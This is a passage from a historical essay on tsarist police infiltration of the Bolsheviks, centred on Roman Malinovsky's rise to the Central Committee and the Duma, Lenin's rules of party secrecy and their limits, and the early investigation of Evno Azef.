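The other was Brendinsky, who forwarded the party's smuggled literature from the town of Dvinsk. Krupskaya, who was Lenin's wife and handled much of his correspondence, describes in *Reminiscences of Lenin* how she caught him. Filipp Goloshchekin, the Moscow delegate, arrived in Paris with Brendinsky and warned her about him. Goloshchekin's father had noticed that Brendinsky was living beyond his means. The police had also arrested Brendinsky two weeks earlier and freed him within days, but had held his visitors.

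Krupskaya asked Brendinsky who he was delivering the literature to, since Moscow complained that none arrived. He gave names at random and said he had forgotten the addresses. She told him that the conference was in Brittany, and Goloshchekin and Zinoviev left for Prague that night, leaving him a note with the same story. According to Krupskaya, Brendinsky never went back to Russia, and the tsarist government bought him a villa outside Paris for 40,000 francs.

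She was proud of having kept a police agent out, but two others were already on their way. Aleksandr Romanov, the bookbinder from Kukushkin's circle in Moscow, came as the delegate of the central industrial region. Zinoviev remembered him as a small, reserved man who knew how to keep quiet and listen. Malinovsky arrived after the sessions had begun, representing the trade unions. Neither had behaved as Brendinsky had, and the party's own organisations had sent them.

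### Why Lenin wanted him

The conference elected a Central Committee of seven by secret ballot: Lenin, Zinoviev, Sergo Ordzhonikidze, Suren Spandarian, Goloshchekin, David Schwartzman and Malinovsky. Zinoviev remembered long private talks with Lenin about the candidates. They hesitated over Goloshchekin and Spandarian, and hardly knew Schwartzman, but everyone, "alas", agreed on Malinovsky because he had an important past. Lenin, who probably counted the votes himself, had the conference announce only his own name and Zinoviev's, and told the others privately that they had won. The secrecy kept most delegates from knowing who ran the party in Russia, but Malinovsky, one of the men Lenin told, was a police agent.

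Malinovsky had few competitors. Many experienced Bolsheviks were already in prison or exile, others had joined rival groups, and the police had arrested some during preparations for the conference. Most of the delegates who came from Russia were young and little known.

He also had qualities Lenin badly needed. The party claimed to speak for industrial workers, but its best-known leaders were intellectuals living abroad. Malinovsky had worked in factories and run a large union. Wolfe describes him as robust, excitable, a heavy drinker, a rude and eloquent speaker, and a gifted leader. ericlee.info's *Roman Malinovsky*, a review of a biography by Carter Elwood, calls him Lenin's favourite proletarian and recalls his nickname, the "Russian Bebel", after August Bebel, the turner who had led Germany's Social Democrats for decades.

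Lenin also wanted Malinovsky in the Duma, where the workers' separate vote gave the party its best chance of winning seats. After the election, Lenin wrote that the Bolsheviks had "an outstanding worker-leader" there for the first time. He contrasted Malinovsky with Grigory Aleksinsky, an earlier Bolshevik deputy who had since broken with Lenin.

### How the police got him elected

The police needed some persuading. In Badayev's account, Malinovsky told them how useful an informer in the Duma would be. Beletsky testified that Malinovsky hoped the seat would make him more important to the police and raise his pay. Senior officials discussed the plan, and the interior minister, Aleksandr Makarov, approved it. Beletsky and Vissarionov then sent coded messages telling the Moscow section to help.

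Malinovsky faced two legal obstacles to election to the Duma. A man with a criminal conviction could not sit in it, so he went back to his native district with police help and bribed someone there for a certificate saying he had never been convicted. A workers' candidate also had to have worked at his factory for six months before the vote. Malinovsky was a few weeks short when he quarrelled with the foreman, who threatened to dismiss him. The police arrested the foreman and held him until the elections were over. The factory dismissed Malinovsky anyway, and he had to bribe a clerk to certify that he was on leave.

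The police also removed Malinovsky's rivals, which was their usual way of promoting an agent. Lenin said in 1917 that they had removed all the Bolshevik candidate's competitors, but he gave no names, so it is hard to know how many people went to prison as a result.

Malinovsky won his Duma seat in October 1912. He was popular and had the party's backing, so he could have won the workers' votes without police help, but he could not legally stand. The officials who arranged his candidacy broke their own government's election law. Varfolomeev records that after the revolution the commission of inquiry decided to charge the police chiefs responsible for provocation with exceeding their powers.

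### How many police agents were in the leadership

Zinoviev's memoir and its editors' notes name eighteen people at the Prague conference. Five were living abroad (Lenin, Zinoviev, Kamenev, Nikolai Semashko and Osip Pyatnitsky), and thirteen came from Russia. The rumour that ten of thirteen delegates were police agents is wrong, though its figure of thirteen may come from the number who came from Russia.

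Zinoviev names two police agents at the conference, Malinovsky and Romanov, and Krupskaya names the same two. Zinoviev had her book in front of him as he wrote, so he is not a fully independent witness. But the Soviet editors who published his memoir in 1989 could use the party's archive, and they did not add anyone. Zinoviev lists three more police agents who got near the conference without attending: Brendinsky, Zhitomirsky, and Miron Chernomazov, who had sat in on a planning meeting at Baku and Tiflis in October 1911. He thought these five were probably all the high-level agents the police had among the Bolsheviks at the time.

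Badayev, one of the six Bolshevik deputies in the fourth Duma, identifies only Malinovsky among them as a police agent, and the police arrested the other five in November 1914. Some accounts say that two of the six worked for the police. The second man they mean is probably Shurkanov, a deputy in the previous Duma whom Krupskaya names as a police agent. Lenin met Shurkanov in Leipzig straight after the Prague Conference, so the police had someone at that meeting as well.

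| Body | People | Known police agents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prague Conference, January 1912 | 18 | 2 | 11% |
| Delegates from Russia at the conference | 13 | 2 | 15% |
| Central Committee elected there | 7 | 1 | 14% |
| Bolshevik deputies in the fourth Duma | 6 | 1 | 17% |

These are minimum figures, and the table covers only two people, since Malinovsky is in every row. The figures don't measure how much the two could see. Of the seven Central Committee members elected at Prague, Lenin and Zinoviev stayed abroad, so Malinovsky was one of five meant for work in Russia. Arrests then reduced their number, and by the summer of 1913 he was about the only prominent Bolshevik still free in Russia, apart from his fellow deputies. ericlee.info lists his positions as head of the Central Committee's Russian Bureau, leader of the deputies and the party's representative to the Socialist International.

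### Beletsky as case officer

The Duma opened on 15 (28) November 1912. From then on Beletsky ran Malinovsky himself, with Vissarionov's help. The St Petersburg police called Malinovsky "X" in their documents and paid for a telephone in his flat, on which he and Beletsky spoke in code. The three men met in the private rooms of restaurants, where Beletsky asked questions he had prepared and Vissarionov wrote down the answers.

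Meeting in restaurants was riskier than using the rented flats that police rules required, since a waiter might have recognised a well-known deputy. But the arrangement kept Malinovsky's reports away from junior officers, who might have sold his name.

Malinovsky sent his speeches to both Lenin and Beletsky before he gave them, and some drafts later turned up with corrections in Beletsky's handwriting. Badayev noticed, at least in hindsight, that the other workers' deputies sought out the most provocative phrases while Malinovsky avoided them. When he read out the Social Democrats' reply to the government's opening declaration, he made what Badayev calls "omissions". Before speaking at public meetings, he agreed with the police on a passage at which they would interrupt him, so he never had to say the dangerous part and the audience saw the police silence him. They did this when he addressed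 a congress of clerical workers in Moscow.

His pay rose steeply. Badayev gives it as 500 roubles a month, later 700, with extra sums for special information. Wolfe adds a step of 600 in between. The Stalin biographer Simon Sebag Montefiore gives 8,000 roubles a year, 1,000 more than the director of the Department of Police earned. These figures are consistent, since four months at 600 and eight at 700 come to exactly 8,000. Over his eighteen months in the Duma, his salary must have totalled between 9,000 and 12,600 roubles before extras. At 700 a month, he earned fourteen times as much as a street watcher.

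### What he gave the police

Malinovsky reported on everything that happened in *Pravda*'s editorial offices, including who came to meetings and what they decided. He also described the paper's finances, so Beletsky could time fines and confiscations for when it could least afford them. He handed over lists of subscribers and donors, which gave the police the names of sympathisers in the factories, most of whom had broken no law.

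Malinovsky told Beletsky about the deputies' plans and their travel routes around the country, and local police used this information to break up their meetings. He once let Beletsky go through the deputies' files and copy what he wanted. He also gave the police copies of Lenin's letters. When a shipment of illegal literature reached St Petersburg after great difficulty, he gave them most of it. The party asked him to set up a secret printing press, which the police soon found. He also helped to start a Bolshevik newspaper in Moscow, which closed as soon as the police arrested its editor.

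Malinovsky also learned about leaks within the police. Lenin sent him to Vladimir Burtsev, the émigré exposer of police agents, to ask which Bolsheviks he suspected. Beletsky also sent him, to find out who in the police was talking to Burtsev. The historian Boris Nikolaevsky, who interviewed Burtsev many times, told Wolfe that Burtsev confided to Malinovsky that a police official named Syrkin was willing to identify an agent close to Lenin. Malinovsky reported this to the head of the Moscow section, and Syrkin lost his post and went to Siberia. Burtsev's own account shows him in a better light, so the detail is uncertain, but both accounts agree that Lenin sent Malinovsky to find out about police agents.

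Malinovsky also helped choose where arrests took place. In February 1913 the police wanted to arrest Yelena Rozmirovich, who was about to become secretary to the Bolshevik deputies. He advised them to wait until she was in Kiev, far from him. Her arrest still aroused suspicion among the Bolsheviks abroad, and he had Beletsky release her.

### The arrests of Sverdlov and Stalin

Beletsky had promised Malinovsky that he would not have to betray individuals, but the police did not keep this promise for the most important ones. Malinovsky helped the police catch Ordzhonikidze in April 1912, three months after both men joined the Central Committee. When Yakov Sverdlov and Joseph Stalin escaped from exile and came to St Petersburg, the Department of Police demanded Malinovsky's help again.

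Sverdlov hid in Badayev's flat in February 1913. The police, acting on information from Malinovsky, were already watching for him. As Badayev tells it, the janitor came to the door one day, described Sverdlov and asked whether he was there. Badayev said he had no strangers in the flat, but Sverdlov clearly had to leave at once.

After dark, Badayev and Malinovsky went outside to look for watchers. They saw nobody and lit cigarettes, the agreed signal. Sverdlov came out into the back courtyard. The two deputies helped him over a wall, across a timber yard, over another wall and out to the embankment, where a cab was waiting. They drove to Malinovsky's flat, and Sverdlov later moved to the home of Grigory Petrovsky, another deputy. The police arrested him there the same night because Malinovsky had telephoned them the address.

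The escape got Sverdlov past the janitor and any watchers in the street, as the deputies had planned, but it could not protect him from Malinovsky, one of the two men who carried it out. By waiting until Sverdlov had reached Petrovsky's home, the police also avoided arresting him at Malinovsky's.

The police arrested Stalin on 23 February 1913, and Badayev remembered Sverdlov's arrest as close to Stalin's. By July both men were in Turukhansk, in northern Siberia, and Malinovsky was warning the police chief there that they planned to escape. David Shub, a biographer of Lenin, gives a date of late summer 1913, which is too late.

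Stalin had been staying indoors, but he came out for a concert in aid of *Pravda* at the Kalashnikov hall. People in hiding could meet their contacts in the crowd at such events. Badayev writes that Malinovsky knew Stalin was going and told the police. In Montefiore's more colourful version, Malinovsky talked Stalin into going, lent him a suit and a silk cravat, and shouted that he would get him freed as detectives led Stalin away.

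### Keeping the party split

Beletsky's instructions had a political aim beyond arrests. He testified that the whole purpose of his direction was to keep the Social Democrats from uniting, on the principle of divide and rule, and that he ordered Malinovsky to deepen the split as much as he could. A united party with legal deputies, newspapers and unions would have been harder to handle than two parties attacking each other. The police therefore targeted conciliators, such as the group Malinovsky had betrayed in Moscow, and were easier on the factions that opposed compromise.

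Lenin also wanted a split, for his own reasons. In the new Duma the six Bolsheviks at first sat in a joint group with seven Mensheviks, and Malinovsky was its deputy chairman. On 18 December 1912 Vissarionov told the interior minister that the six might be persuaded to break away. He added that Lenin supported this, and cited a letter of Lenin's that Malinovsky had supplied. The joint group broke up in late 1913.

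The police probably did not cause the break. Lenin had decided on a separate party by the time of the Prague Conference, and Zinoviev says he wanted the rupture and got it there. Nor did Malinovsky always push for a split. In November 1912 Lenin urged him not to unite with the Mensheviks, but he then read a conciliatory speech in the Duma, apparently to avoid drawing attention to himself. The order did make him much harder to detect, because when he argued for separation, as both the police and Lenin wanted, he looked to Bolsheviks like a loyal follower of Lenin.

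When the Central Committee met in Kraków at the turn of 1912 and 1913, *Pravda* needed an editor. Stalin favoured Stepan Shaumian, a Bolshevik from the Caucasus, but Malinovsky persuaded Lenin to appoint Chernomazov, the police agent who had attended the planning meeting for Prague. Malinovsky may not have known that Chernomazov was also an agent. Police agents now led the party's deputies and edited its daily newspaper, its two legal means of reaching the mass of workers.

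### Dzhunkovsky ends it

A change of officials, not the Bolsheviks, put a stop to this. In 1913 Vladimir Dzhunkovsky became deputy interior minister in charge of the police, and over the following winter he replaced Beletsky and Vissarionov with his own men. In the spring he decided to get rid of Malinovsky.

Dzhunkovsky testified that he could not tolerate a police agent as a deputy. Badayev did not believe him, and thought that Malinovsky's work as a Bolshevik had gone further than the police dared allow, or that new officials wanted to discredit the old ones. Lenin also guessed that Malinovsky had become too closely involved with *Pravda* and the deputies. Dzhunkovsky had reason in 1917 to present himself as principled, but fear of a scandal is still his most likely motive. The government had been through the Azef affair only five years earlier, and the exposure of a police agent whom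 the police had helped elect to parliament would have been at least as embarrassing. Badayev and Lenin were bound to prefer an explanation in which the party had become too strong for the police.

The Duma suspended the Social Democratic deputies for fifteen sittings. While the Bolsheviks discussed how to respond, Malinovsky argued that they should all leave the Duma and call on the masses for revolutionary action, but they refused. Badayev later concluded that he was preparing an excuse for his own exit.

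On 8 (21) May 1914, the day after the suspended deputies returned, Malinovsky walked into the office of the Duma's president, Mikhail Rodzyanko, threw his resignation on the table and said goodbye. Petrovsky went to him twice to demand an explanation on behalf of the other deputies. Malinovsky, close to hysteria, shouted that they could put him on trial but he would not speak. He left the country that evening with 6,000 roubles from the police, nearly nine months' pay at his highest rate.

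Rodzyanko already knew why. In Badayev's account, an anonymous caller read Rodzyanko the suspended deputies' planned statement on the morning of their return. He made inquiries, and Dzhunkovsky told him that Malinovsky was a police agent. That would date the disclosure to 7 May. Lenin (1917), in *Prosecute Rodzyanko and Junkovsky for Concealing an Agent Provocateur!*, reports that the inquiry found both men knew by then. Lenin (1917), in *How Rodzyanko is Trying to Justify Himself*, quotes Rodzyanko as telling a newspaper that Dzhunkovsky had informed him earlier, on 22 April, after making him give his word of honour to tell no one. The inquiry had established only the latest possible date, so Rodzyanko's is compatible with its finding and may well be right.

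Neither man warned the Duma's parties, and Rodzyanko kept his promise of secrecy until the revolution. Malinovsky went to Lenin in Austrian Poland, where a party inquiry cleared him.

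## How the Bolsheviks tried to keep the police out

Malinovsky reached the top of a party that had taken secrecy seriously for ten years. Revolutionaries used false names, ciphers and safe addresses, and told each person only what their work required. They called these practices *konspiratsiya*, or conspiratorial rules. Lenin had set out the reasoning behind them in 1902, most of which concerned avoiding detection.

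### Lenin's case for a small organisation

In *What Is To Be Done?*, Lenin started from the failures of the 1890s. Students would form a study circle, get to know some workers, print leaflets and move on to strikes and demonstrations. The police already knew the leaders from their student days. They waited until they had enough evidence for a case, then arrested most of the circle and left a few members free "for breeding". A writer Lenin quotes thought a young agitator could work for perhaps four to six months before the arrests.

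The journal *Svoboda* blamed this on relying on too few people. It argued that the police could easily wipe out "a dozen wise men", but could not destroy an organisation that took in the masses. Lenin replied that *Svoboda* had confused the movement with the organisation. Nobody could arrest the whole workers' movement, but the police kept arresting the committees that were supposed to lead it. He then made five claims:

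1. No revolutionary movement lasts without a stable group of leaders who keep the work going.
2. The more people the movement draws in, the more it needs such a group, because demagogues can easily mislead newcomers.
3. The group should consist mainly of full-time revolutionaries.
4. Under an autocracy, the more the group limits itself to full-time members trained to evade the political police, the harder it is to catch.
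5. More people from every class will then be able to join the movement and work in it.

Lenin thought a mass organisation could never keep secrets. He cited rules drawn up in St Petersburg by the "Economists", Social Democrats who put the struggle over wages and conditions first. The rules ran to 52 paragraphs and provided for elected groups in every factory, written records and monthly accounts for subscribers. Lenin called the scheme for a workers' fund "a very paradise for the police". He wanted about a dozen professionals to handle all the secret work, including drafting leaflets, making plans and appointing district leaders.

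The fifth claim follows from dividing the work. Many people who could never become full-time revolutionaries could still each do one small job. The police would struggle to catch them all and would get little evidence from any one of them. If thousands of people passed illegal newspapers around, prosecuting each reader would become pointless.

Lenin rejected elections on the same grounds. He argued that democracy needs both publicity and a vote. German Social Democrats could choose their leaders sensibly because everyone could follow a politician's career in the press, but a Russian revolutionary had to hide his identity from nine out of ten of the voters. Lenin therefore relied on strict selection and on what he called "complete, comradely, mutual confidence". He thought members would still be held to account, since real revolutionaries would "stop at nothing" to get rid of an unworthy comrade.

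In September 1902 Lenin set out a plan in *A Letter to a Comrade on Our Organisational Tasks*, written for a Social Democrat in St Petersburg. The editors of the party newspaper would stay abroad, where the gendarmes could not reach them, and a Central Committee would direct the practical work. Each city would have a small committee that chose its own new members. If the committee was too large to meet safely, it would pick an executive of five or fewer, with substitutes ready in case of arrests. It would also appoint factory groups and district groups, and the district groups would do little except deliver literature. Only a designated person from each circle could meet the committee.

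The party centre was the one large exception to this compartmentation, because Lenin wanted it to know as much as possible about who belonged to every group. Each circle was to give the centre the names and addresses of several members, so that it could find replacements after arrests and warn others about police agents. A police agent at the centre could therefore learn about every circle, even though a raid on one circle would do limited damage.

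Lenin recalled in his 1904 preface that the *Letter* at first passed from hand to hand in manuscript. Trotsky's *Our Political Tasks*, a 1904 attack on Lenin, treats it and the earlier pamphlet as parts of a single "organisational plan". The police could study the plan too, since they found copies in raids in at least seven cities, from Riga to Irkutsk, between 1902 and 1905.

### The rules and what they blocked

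The table gives a rough judgement of how much each of the party's measures hindered the police's three sources of information: street watchers, opened mail and police agents.

| Measure | Street watchers | Opened mail | Police agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vouching for recruits and testing them | No | No | Kept out strangers |
| False names and passports | Slightly | Yes | No |
| Code names, ciphers and invisible ink | No | Partly | No |
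| Safe addresses and couriers | Slightly | Yes | No |
| Small, appointed committees | Partly | No | Limited those in the lower ranks |
| Silence under interrogation | No | No | Made recruitment harder |
| Leaders abroad | Inside Russia only | No | No |
| Legal work as cover | Partly | No | No |

The *Letter* called for trusted members to interview and cross-examine candidates for a factory group and, if necessary, test them. The city committee was then to approve the list. Elsewhere newcomers depended on acquaintances to vouch for them, which could take months. These checks made it hard for the police to send in a stranger, but they seldom needed to, because they could recruit someone the Bolsheviks already trusted. A police agent could also benefit from his friends' reputations. Zinoviev writes that Aleksandr Romanov, the bookbinder who informed on the Prague Conference, had won the confidence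 of Nikolai Bukharin and other leading Moscow Bolsheviks.

Members also judged one another by how well they followed the rules. In early 1912 one worker kept his distance from Nikolai Bogdanov, a union secretary with several dozen followers, because Bogdanov had large amounts of illegal literature in his flat and let all sorts of people visit. Bogdanov turned out to be a police agent. Romanov, another agent, listened and said little, so his behaviour gave no such warning.

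False names and papers worked best against officials who checked documents. Zinoviev lived in Paris on a passport in the name of Shatsky. When Lenin was in Kraków, just outside the Russian Empire, the party sent people across the frontier on borrowed passes. Krupskaya coached them to answer *jestem*, Polish for "present", when they heard the pass owner's name, and Stalin once crossed this way.

A false name was less useful against watchers, who were not supposed to know whom they were following. Serge found that their reports used nicknames such as "Blondie" or "the Housekeeper". Analysts turned these reports into tables showing whom a person visited, how often and for how long. The tables could reveal an important member before the police knew his name. A police agent could also supply the name. The police raided the party's passport office in February 1909 using information from Yulia Serova,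 the deputy's wife who informed on the party from 1907 to 1910.

In letters, members used code names, wrote in invisible ink between the lines of a harmless text, and put names and addresses into cipher. In a letter of December 1902, Lenin called the editorial board of *Iskra* ("The Spark"), the newspaper he helped to edit abroad, "Fyokla", a woman's name. The postal clerks had to find the hidden text and break the cipher before they could learn much. These methods did not protect a letter once the recipient had read and kept it. In January 1910, after Serova had betrayed a worker active in the legal movement, the police searched his flat and found two letters from Zinoviev telling him how to make use of a congress on alcoholism.

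The Bolsheviks used couriers to avoid the post. When they did post letters, they sent them to a safe address, usually the home of someone with no police record, so that the real recipient's name did not appear on the envelope. Lenin wanted only reliable people to have the editors' addresses. Police watchers could still follow a courier to the door, and a courier who worked for the police knew the addresses at both ends.

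The small committees gave an ordinary informer little to report. Tchernomordik (1932), in *L'attitude des bolchéviks devant les juges*, a pamphlet about Bolsheviks under arrest and on trial, maintains that the party's secrecy kept watchers and police agents from learning more than a few episodes or aspects of its work. This is believable for informers in the lower ranks but wrong for the best-placed ones, such as Serova, who in 1908 told the police about every meeting of the Central Committee and who belonged to the party's committees.

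Filling vacant posts by appointment also made it easier for the police to promote an agent by arresting the people above him. The few members still free chose the replacements, and the wider membership had no vote and often did not know who had been chosen.

Keeping the leaders abroad protected them and their lists from raids, but every instruction then had to cross a frontier by post or courier. It also put the leaders within reach of the police's Paris office, which had agents among the émigrés.

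Legal unions, clubs and newspapers gave members an innocent reason to meet. A watcher learned less from seeing two workers enter a union office than from seeing them enter a private flat. Legal societies also took over work that did not need to be secret, and Lenin claimed in 1920 that combining legal and secret work had limited the damage Malinovsky did. But almost anyone could join these societies. Lenin himself had warned in 1902 that the police used them to spot the "fiery ones" and to plant agents in the illegal organisations. Malinovsky later made his reputation in a legal union before he came to Lenin.

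### Silence under interrogation

The police usually began recruiting an agent by arresting him, so a prisoner's behaviour under questioning mattered to the whole party. The Bolsheviks advised members to refuse to testify. The advice came from Aleksandr Mikhailov of the People's Will, who urged his comrades to explain nothing, however much the police seemed to know.

Tchernomordik explains why by describing a typical interrogation. The police left the prisoner alone for a month or two while they studied him and put pressure on his family. After the usual threats or sympathy, the officer told the prisoner where he had been on a certain day and what he had discussed at a certain meeting, and claimed that the prisoner's comrades had given the police this information.

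A prisoner who tried to explain these facts away usually contradicted himself and gave the police new leads. The officer could also warn him that other revolutionaries would see his statement and might kill him for it, then offer to keep it secret if he became a police agent. A prisoner who had said nothing was much harder to blackmail in this way.

Even a well-meant statement to the police could do harm. In Kharkov in the early 1900s, a popular worker named Voeikov told the gendarmes everything he knew. One of his comrades then confirmed part of the story and denied the rest, hoping to confuse the gendarmes and clear the others. Instead, the comrade gave them a good deal of new evidence and was nearly listed as a traitor himself.

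The authorities could exile a prisoner without a trial, even if he stayed silent. The police could also put an informer in the next cell to tap questions through the wall, so the party expected members to be as secretive in prison as outside. Tchernomordik adds that after 1905 officers replaced friendly conversation with systematic torture. He was writing for Communists who faced arrest in other countries, and he had reason to stress the enemy's cruelty, but the Warsaw section's beatings partly support his claim.

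Nor could the rule help when the police already had something on the prisoner, as they did with Malinovsky's criminal record.

### Smuggling the party's literature

Getting printed matter into Russia tested most of these rules at once, because many people handled each load. Osip Piatnitsky (also spelt Pyatnitsky), who joined the *Iskra* group in 1901, did much of this work and described his underground years in *Memoirs of a Bolshevik* (1926).

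According to Jewish Socialist's *The Man Who Was Friday*, when *Iskra* was printed in London, Piatnitsky had to find ways to get it to readers in Russia. The Bund, a Jewish socialist organisation in the Russian Empire, carried the first issues in through its own network. The people who packed the parcels did not need to know much about Russian politics. In 1905 the Bolsheviks in St Petersburg received a consignment of Bund publications because a German worker had sent everything he had.

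According to *The Man Who Was Friday (3) Triumph and Tragedy* (2011), Piatnitsky organised the smuggling of literature from Leipzig, where German Social Democrats printed it, after he returned abroad in 1908. After Lenin moved to Kraków, literature and people crossed the frontier by the same means. Nikolai Krylenko, who lived in Lublin on the Russian side, arranged the secret meetings there.

False papers, couriers and changing routes could get parcels past customs officers and watchers. But whoever ran a stage of the route had to know where the parcels came from and where they were going, and the police placed agents in several of these jobs. The preface to *Memorias de un bolchevique*, the Spanish edition of Piatnitsky's memoirs, reports that Yakov Zhitomirsky took over from Piatnitsky in Berlin in 1905, and that Brendinsky at times directed distribution inside Russia. The police used information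 from Serova to block the route through Vilna. After inspecting the Moscow section in April 1912, Vissarionov boasted that the police had "the whole propaganda supply in our hands".

The smuggler he had in mind may have been Brendinsky, whom Krupskaya had caught three months earlier, or someone who replaced him. The party had to give the smuggler addresses so that he could make deliveries, so he did not need to break a cipher or follow anyone to learn them.

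Vissarionov was exaggerating, however. Serge points out that the police could stop only part of the supply, because seizing too much would have exposed their agents. Brendinsky had aroused suspicion partly because his deliveries never reached Moscow. The Bolsheviks would never have caught him through secrecy alone, and he might have gone undetected for longer if he had delivered more.

The Prague Conference shows the value and the limits of telling people only what they needed to know. Zinoviev contradicts himself about whether anyone suspected Zhitomirsky by then, writing that the Bolsheviks had no suspicions in 1912 but also that they had kept him at some distance in 1911 because of unconfirmed ones. Either way, the organisers could keep the details from him without settling whether he was a traitor, because he had no part in the conference. They could not do the same with Romanov and Malinovsky,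 who were delegates and needed to know where to go.

### The weak point in Lenin's argument

In his fourth claim, Lenin treats the police as outsiders looking for the organisation. The claim is sound against watchers and postal clerks, because a small group of trained people holds fewer meetings, sends fewer letters and makes fewer mistakes. But a police agent inside the group does not have to look for anything. Giving all the secret work to a few people reduces the number who can betray it but increases how much each of them can betray. Researchers use mathematical models of secrecy to try to measure this trade-off.

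In the *Letter*, Lenin admitted that centralisation could ruin the movement if the centre included "an incapable person invested with tremendous power". He thought neither elections nor written rules could prevent this, so members would have to protest to the centre and, in the worst case, remove the person. That might work against incompetence, which members could see, but a successful police agent was likely to be good at his party work, and if he sat at the centre, he would receive the complaints.

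To protect the party from spies, Lenin wanted special groups, including some in the factories, to track down and expose informers. He thought killing informers was sometimes unavoidable but wrong as a regular practice. These groups could watch the lower ranks, but they had no authority over the leaders who received their warnings. When Lenin later wanted to know which Bolsheviks the spy-hunter Burtsev suspected, he sent Malinovsky, who was himself a police agent, to ask.

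Lenin's best defence is that no open party could have survived. Polish socialists had tried broad workers' benefit funds with an extensive organisation, and gave them up when they found that the funds only provided "rich harvests for the gendarmes". Lenin's opponents in the party had no convincing answer to this. But it shows only that the party needed secrecy, not that it had to rely on mutual confidence alone. Lenin wrote as if the only alternative was "general democratic control", with every member able to judge every leader. A secret party could have used narrower checks, such as comparing each set of arrests with the list of people who had known the plans, or asking someone outside the leadership to look into a candidate's past before his promotion.

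The police also penetrated open organisations, including charities and learned societies. Malinovsky spent eighteen months in public view as a deputy. Newspapers reported his speeches and Mensheviks looked for his mistakes, but nobody proved that he was a police agent, so publicity would not necessarily have exposed him sooner.

A police agent in a legal union would have done a different kind of damage, though, because many of the things he could report were discussed openly anyway. Malinovsky knew where people in hiding were sleeping. Lenin's system protected members well from a police agent at the bottom of the party but badly from one at the top. Krupskaya later argued that police agents got party workers into trouble and weakened the organisation but could not stop the working-class movement. Even if she was right about the movement, the organisation was still vulnerable.

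### What the Communist International taught

The Communist International (Comintern), founded in Moscow in 1919 to direct Communist parties worldwide, passed on what the Bolsheviks had learned. Piatnitsky joined its leadership in 1921. His articles from 1924 and 1925, listed in Marxists Internet Archive's *Osip Piatnitsky Archive*, cover factory cells and the division of work among their members, much as the *Letter* had. Tchernomordik's pamphlet on silence under interrogation came out in French in Paris.

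In February 1932 the Comintern's journal, The Communist International, published a long article on police agents, "The Struggle Against the Provocateur". It told Communists to assume that the police could get into any party, and to be ashamed only of failing to expose an agent. It said that parties that kept quiet about exposures to protect their reputation were helping the police. When one party expelled an agent in a province without announcing it, he rejoined in another district and carried on until a comrade who knew him happened to visit.

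Much of the advice repeated the old conspiratorial rules. Members were not to gossip, and leaders were to decide in advance how people should behave under questioning and at trial. Members who broke the rules of secrecy were to receive the same punishment as those who departed from the party's political line. Illegal parties were to divide their work properly and combine it with legal activity.

Other parts went beyond the 1902 plan. Parties were to investigate the circumstances of every mass arrest, because mass arrests were "impossible without betrayal". This was an overstatement, since watchers or a captured address book could also lead the police to a whole group, but the investigations would still have been worthwhile. In 1902 Lenin had offered mutual confidence as a substitute for open control, whereas the journal wrote that confidence in a revolutionary party rested above all on "organised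 mutual control".

This was an improvement, but it might not have caught another agent like Malinovsky. According to the article itself, the police often held off on arrests to keep an agent in place for years. Inquiries into arrests would miss such an agent. The article also gives ordinary members no way to check their leaders.

Greater suspicion also caused harm. According to the article, the police spread false rumours of treachery to hide their real agents, and rival Communist groups in India and Korea had spent years accusing one another. But the article also warned that the police exploited every factional fight against the Comintern's line. This warning made it easier for leaders to treat critics as suspects. At a later Central Committee meeting, Piatnitsky rejected the Soviet secret police's accusations against other Communists. The secret police arrested him too, and he was shot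 in October 1938.

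## How suspected police agents were investigated and cleared

Secrecy did little against a police agent whom the party already trusted. Once someone was suspected, the outcome depended on who investigated and what they accepted as proof. The Socialist Revolutionaries heard warnings about Evno Azef for more than five years before they believed them. The Bolsheviks investigated Roman Malinovsky in 1914 and cleared him. Both parties at first treated the accusers as the offenders, and neither had conclusive evidence until it came from the police.

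### The warnings about Azef

Azef began informing in the early 1890s as a student in Germany, where one of his professors privately called him "dieser Spion" (that spy). Varfolomeev (2013), in *Yevno Azef*, names seven party members who suspected him at some point. The first accusation came in 1903. In early 1906 police agents in Saratov, on the Volga, told the party's Central Committee that Azef was an informer, and a police employee in a southern city reported the same that autumn. The "Saratov letter" followed in the autumn of 1907 and contained specific facts that the party could easily have checked.

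The Socialist Revolutionary leaders dismissed all the allegations against Azef. Grigory Gershuni, who had run the Battle Organisation before him, was already gravely ill when he heard in late 1907 that Azef was accused of being a police agent. He wanted to go to Russia with Azef and kill the tsar to clear Azef's name.

*The Sherlock Holmes of the Revolution* (Kronenbitter, 1967) describes an earlier warning to the party. In 1905, a veiled woman delivered a letter to a member of the underground in St Petersburg. Its unknown writer named two police spies in the Battle Organisation, a former convict called "T." and the engineer Azef. The revolutionaries took the letter for a police trick because Azef organised assassinations for them. Azef recognised "T." as Tatarov, whom he knew to be another police agent, and called for an inquiry to draw attention away from himself.

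A commission questioned Tatarov. He admitted nothing that proved the charge, but he contradicted himself, and the party suspended him. It then had him killed at his home, on Azef's motion.

Tatarov was guilty, so the commission was right to suspect him. This should also have changed the party's opinion of the letter, because its writer had been right about one police agent and had named Azef on the same page. The leaders acted on the accusation against Tatarov but still treated the one against Azef as a trick.

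Leon Trotsky, whom Varfolomeev quotes, thought that Azef's skill as an actor explained little of his success. Azef betrayed people who opposed him or worked without him, which pleased the police and removed his rivals. He then let some assassinations succeed, which restored his standing with the revolutionaries. Trotsky thought that terrorism itself had put the party under a "collective hypnosis", and that even gross blunders might not have ruined Azef, its hero. Trotsky was a Social Democrat who opposed terrorism and was glad to blame it. Still, the party ignored many warnings, which suggests that he was largely right about the blunders.

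### Burtsev's inquiry

Vladimir Burtsev had been a terrorist in the 1880s. By 1905 he was a propagandist and journalist, and the younger revolutionaries respected him but thought him too gentle for their work. He belonged to no committee and knew nothing of planned attacks. This made his inquiries harder, but it also meant he owed Azef nothing. He kept files on fellow revolutionaries and police officials, and looked for a pattern in the party's failures.

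Burtsev noticed that Azef was almost never present at an assassination attempt. Azef was the only person who knew every team's plans, and although the police eventually made arrests in each team, he always got away. Burtsev also thought Azef's furious demand for Tatarov's death was excessive. None of this was strong evidence, since a careful commander would also know all the plans and stay away from the bombs.

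Better evidence came from Mikhail Bakai, who worked for the Warsaw security section and wanted to change sides. He approached Burtsev in St Petersburg, probably in late 1906. (Kronenbitter gives the year as 1908, which leaves hardly enough time for what followed.) Burtsev persuaded him to stay in his post and collect the names of police agents. Someone among the revolutionaries reported this to the police, who arrested Bakai and sent him to Siberia. He escaped and brought Burtsev the police code name of the man who had betrayed him, "Raskin".

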